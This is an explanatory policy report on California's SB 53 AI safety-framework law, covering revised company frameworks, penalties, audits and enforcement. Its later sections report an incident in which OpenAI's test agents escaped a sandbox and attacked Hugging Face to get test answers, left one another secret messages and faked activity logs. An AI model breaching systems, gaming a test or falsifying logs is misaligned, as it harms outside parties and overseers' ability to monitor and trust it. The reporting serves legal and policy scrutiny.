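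The law's approach may also have influenced Anthropic's nonbinding public goals. Anthropic wrote that these goals borrow from the transparency approach it had supported in AI legislation. The company applied to its own policy the idea that publishing a goal and reporting progress can create useful pressure without a binding rule.

Anthropic's revision of its scaling policy gives mixed support to the case for publicity. The company explained the changes at length and added new disclosures, including risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, but public attention did not stop it from loosening its commitments. Because the policy is voluntary, the revision doesn't show how well SB 53's requirement to justify changes works.

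xAI's next framework is closer to what critics of the law would predict. The version that xAI (2026) made effective on 30 June 2026 contains neither of the two numerical limits. xAI now promises to proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, based on an overall judgment of the evidence. That makes a violation harder to prove. xAI gives no reason for the change in the document, although SB 53 would allow it to publish a justification elsewhere.

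Another plausible explanation is the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, whose terms xAI used in rewriting much of the document. The new version, from June, does not name SB 53, which leaves some doubt about whether it replaced the December version for California's purposes. xAI also strengthened the document in some ways, adding manipulation as a risk, a full risk assessment at least once a year, and a security goal that takes account of state-sponsored attackers.

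Other companies moved in the opposite direction. Meta added loss of control to the risks it evaluates and promised detailed reports on its frontier releases. Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The same analysis found that the new governance section was thin and that there was still little external accountability.

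Companies were also weakening commitments before SB 53 applied. SaferAI's researchers found that earlier revisions had made some commitments less specific or less strong without clear justification. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had revised the policy three times by May 2025. A weaker commitment in 2026 therefore doesn't by itself show that the law caused the change. Better evidence would come from comparing companies that SB 53 covers with similar companies that it doesn't, or from a company's internal discussion of why it removed a clause.

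### Using one framework in several jurisdictions

The EU AI Act also imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a provider can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice that, like SB 53, requires a safety framework. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework both as the framework that California requires and as the public summary of its European one.

The European rules are more demanding in several respects. SB 53 specifies which topics a framework must cover, while the EU code also sets criteria for how a company should manage risk and requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, OpenAI has committed to deciding every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It has also committed to drafting a plan to fix any failure to follow the code that it finds when assessing its framework.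 SB 53 requires it to review its framework once a year and does not require such a plan.

Europe's list of risks is also longer. It includes harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, which does not fit easily within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI covers it in the shared document but describes its approach as exploratory. xAI added it in June and attributed the term to the EU code. Anthropic's July description of its compliance framework includes manipulation, which its December 2025 announcement had not mentioned. Californians reading a framework may therefore find commitments that exist mainly because of European rules.

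The American state laws are closer to one another. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the act largely into line with SB 53, according to *The new frontier*, an analysis by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. But New York has an oversight office for AI, while California divides oversight among existing agencies.

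Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It requires AI laboratories to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, a requirement no other American jurisdiction had at the time, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The consultancy KPMG suggested in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) that the three states' similar requirements could become a national standard in practice.

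Using one framework for several jurisdictions saves a company work and gives readers a single document to follow. But a broken promise could then cause legal trouble in several jurisdictions at once, which gives the company more reason to write cautiously. Illinois's audits could partly offset this incentive, since an auditor with access to internal records can discover broken promises that outsiders would miss, although vague promises would leave the auditor little to check.

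## Who enforces the requirement, and how has it worked in practice?

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties that back the framework requirement. *California § 22757.15* (2025), the penalty section of the Business and Professions Code, gives him four grounds. A large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish, or to send to the state, a compliant document that the law requires;
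- makes a false or misleading statement that § 22757.12(e) prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. No agency can impose it without going to court.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are implementing and following their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that was reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, announces that its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, and a software error in the test later turns out to have inflated the figure. The exception probably protects Alder,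 unless its engineers had already warned managers about the error.

The other three grounds have no good-faith exception, so a company that breaks its own framework because of a sincere misreading has still failed to comply.

The penalty section also applies only to large frontier developers. Birch, the invented company below the revenue threshold, has some duties under SB 53 but owes no penalty under § 22757.15 if it ignores them. The state would have to use another law against it.

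### What is one violation?

The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's revenue. But SB 53 does not define "violation", and the total could be much higher if one broken promise counts as many violations.

Suppose Alder, with revenue of $700 million, releases the model whose safeguards block 97% of attempts instead of the promised 99%, and keeps it in service for 90 days. Alder owes at most $1 million (0.14% of its revenue) if the release is the violation, but up to $90 million (about 13%) if each day is a separate violation. Alder would point out that legislators usually write "per day" when they want daily penalties, and did not do so in SB 53. The state could reply that the duty to comply lasts as long as the model is in use. Nolan reported in February 2026 that penalties could run into millions of dollars depending on a violation's severity and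 duration, which assumes something closer to the state's reading.

### Penalties and audits in earlier drafts

In July 2025 Wiener agreed to a graded scale of penalties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month, *SB 53* (2025), sets out the tiers.

| Violation | Maximum penalty in the July 2025 amendments |
|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation |
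| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 |
| Knowing, with such a risk | $1 million the first time, $10 million after that |

By September the bill set a single maximum penalty of $1 million. This lowered the maximum from $10 million for a company that knowingly endangers people more than once, but raised it from $10,000 for a company that files a document late by mistake. The bill also dropped the 30-day grace period for late filings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the new maximum among the concessions to opponents, describing it as a cut from $10 million to $1 million.

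The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They were probably too worried about the amount, because a court has to scale the penalty to the severity of the violation, but their concern about the lost grace period was reasonable. The committee called the new scheme much more lenient than that of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, rising to 30% for repeat offenses, and let the Attorney General seek court orders as well as money.

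The July amendments also required a yearly independent audit, starting in 2030 to give a market for AI auditors time to develop. The auditor would have judged whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and identified any passage too unclear to judge compliance against, such as Alder's promise of "appropriate" safeguards. A summary would have gone to the Attorney General. The committee argued that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves honestly without oversight, just as teachers don't let students grade their own exams.

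Legislators removed the audits two months later. ARI, an advocacy group, objected that this left no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Anthropic supported the amended bill. It argued in its letter to the committee that companies would be publicly accountable for their commitments or face monetary penalties, and that without the law, competition might push them to cut back their safety programs.

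Other amendments reduced ARI's sources of information. The July version sent incident reports to the Attorney General, while the final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, which cannot sue. The September amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so SB 53 does not protect an outside tester who reports that a company skipped a step in its framework. It still protects employees who work on these risks.

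### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation came about five weeks after the requirement took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first model it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

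The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that this rating required. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under the heading "Evading the rules".

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. According to Nolan, it conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous but said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

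The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the text unambiguous.

The outcome of a lawsuit would depend largely on which reading the court accepted. Under the Midas Project's reading, the state would need to prove only that OpenAI rated the model High, which OpenAI itself announced, and that the safeguards were missing. Under OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says nobody can yet measure directly.

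OpenAI put its clarification in the system card. If the clarification only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI had no further duty. If it changed what the framework required, OpenAI arguably had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Under the good-faith exception, a court might also find that OpenAI broke its framework but that its public statement of confidence was not a violation because it was honest and reasonable.

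The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models, one of them unreleased, escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to the test. An independent investigation found that about 700 agents took part, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

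A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

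The incident was clearly not reportable under most of the statute's categories. It was not a reportable loss of control because nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign that it caused anything near $1 billion in damage. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has blamed the law's compute threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation, but lowering the threshold would not have changed the injury requirement.

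The category for deception is harder to apply. Mission Local reported that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. According to KQED, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. The state could have argued that the faked logs were reportable, though it would also have had to show that they demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The official remarks that Mission Local quoted do not address the logs.

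The July 2025 draft would have made a report much more likely. It covered loss of control that damaged property, even if nobody was hurt, and deception, even if it did not increase catastrophic risk. It would also have required developers to report the first time a model reached one of their own danger thresholds. European law already went further than California's. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable there.

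An incident that a company doesn't have to report can still be evidence that it broke its framework. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Calvin noted that OpenAI had promised to have particular safeguards in place at that level before continuing development. But by then OpenAI had designated a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its legal document, so the state would first have to establish that the promise was enforceable.

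Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state had no audits to consult, and OpenAI had revealed the intrusion voluntarily.

### *People v. OpenAI*

In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball reported on 2 October that Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation and that his office had then subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

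In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it had appropriate safeguards while not following its own internal policies. The complaint also describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on a foreign government's health database, and states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

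These allegations resemble two of the grounds in § 22757.15, breaking a framework and misleading the public about risk. But the caption cites California's unfair competition law and the public nuisance provision of the Civil Code, not § 22757.15 or any other part of SB 53. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes accusations that match those two laws: deceptive claims about safety and the development of models that could put the public at risk.

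SB 53 could still play a part through the unfair competition law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices and lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other statutes. The state could therefore base a claim on a developer's failure to follow its framework without seeking SB 53's own penalty. The complaint's opening allegations do not mention SB 53, and whether the later counts rely on it is unconfirmed. The "internal policies" in the complaint may also be different documents from the published framework.

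Bonta had practical reasons to choose the older laws. Under § 22757.15 he can recover only money, but the unfair competition and nuisance laws let him ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Those laws also don't require him to prove that a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, that the risk was catastrophic as SB 53 defines it, or that a vaguely worded framework prohibited what OpenAI did. The unfair competition law's penalty is only $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, but a company that makes misleading statements to a large public can accumulate many violations.

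Before the suit, OpenAI had presented the intrusion as an unexpected failure it was learning from. It wrote that the incident pointed to a need for better alignment of its models, stronger protections during evaluations and closer monitoring of internal tests, according to KQED. It later said that its new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. Mission Local reported that OpenAI acknowledged it had detected irregular activity in May. This supports the state's account but does not establish that anyone at OpenAI understood what the activity meant. The court has yet to test the allegations.

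The complaint is also relevant to ARI's criticism that SB 53 lacks verification. The Attorney General can subpoena a company, so he does not depend entirely on tips. But he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is accurate, subpoenas are a slower way to check compliance than an audit. He also issued them only after the intrusion had become public.

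### What could change enforcement

OpenAI, which did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, has since asked California to strengthen the law. On 21 August 2026 it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that the request came in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act.

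Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could give OpenAI a "moat" because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the monitoring. He added that the protections might be necessary anyway. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the duty only to large frontier developers, as they did with the framework requirement.

Audits would do more to help the state prove a company broke its framework. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. SB 813, the state's 2026 law on auditors, leaves audits voluntary. Newsom's office recommended mandatory verification two days after the suit, but it is not yet law.

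The federal government could weaken or end enforcement. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for legislation to override them. The order cannot overturn SB 53 by itself, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. In August The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked, while OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, hoped for a national law with mandatory safety standards in early 2027. Depending on its wording, such a law could displace only § 22757.15, or also limit the use of older laws like those cited in Bonta's suit.

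Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document to replace some of the state requirements if it is at least as strict. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw this as a possible basis for a national system of incident reporting.

A voluntary agreement may bring in outside auditors sooner. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026 in an accord signed at the White House in September, Reuters reported. How much this helps California depends on what the companies let the auditors examine. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to investigate, but Mission Local reported that the review covered only 18 days and that the researchers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response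 had worked. The Attorney General would need that information to enforce a framework. SB 53 does not require companies to give him their auditors' full findings, so he would probably have to subpoena them.
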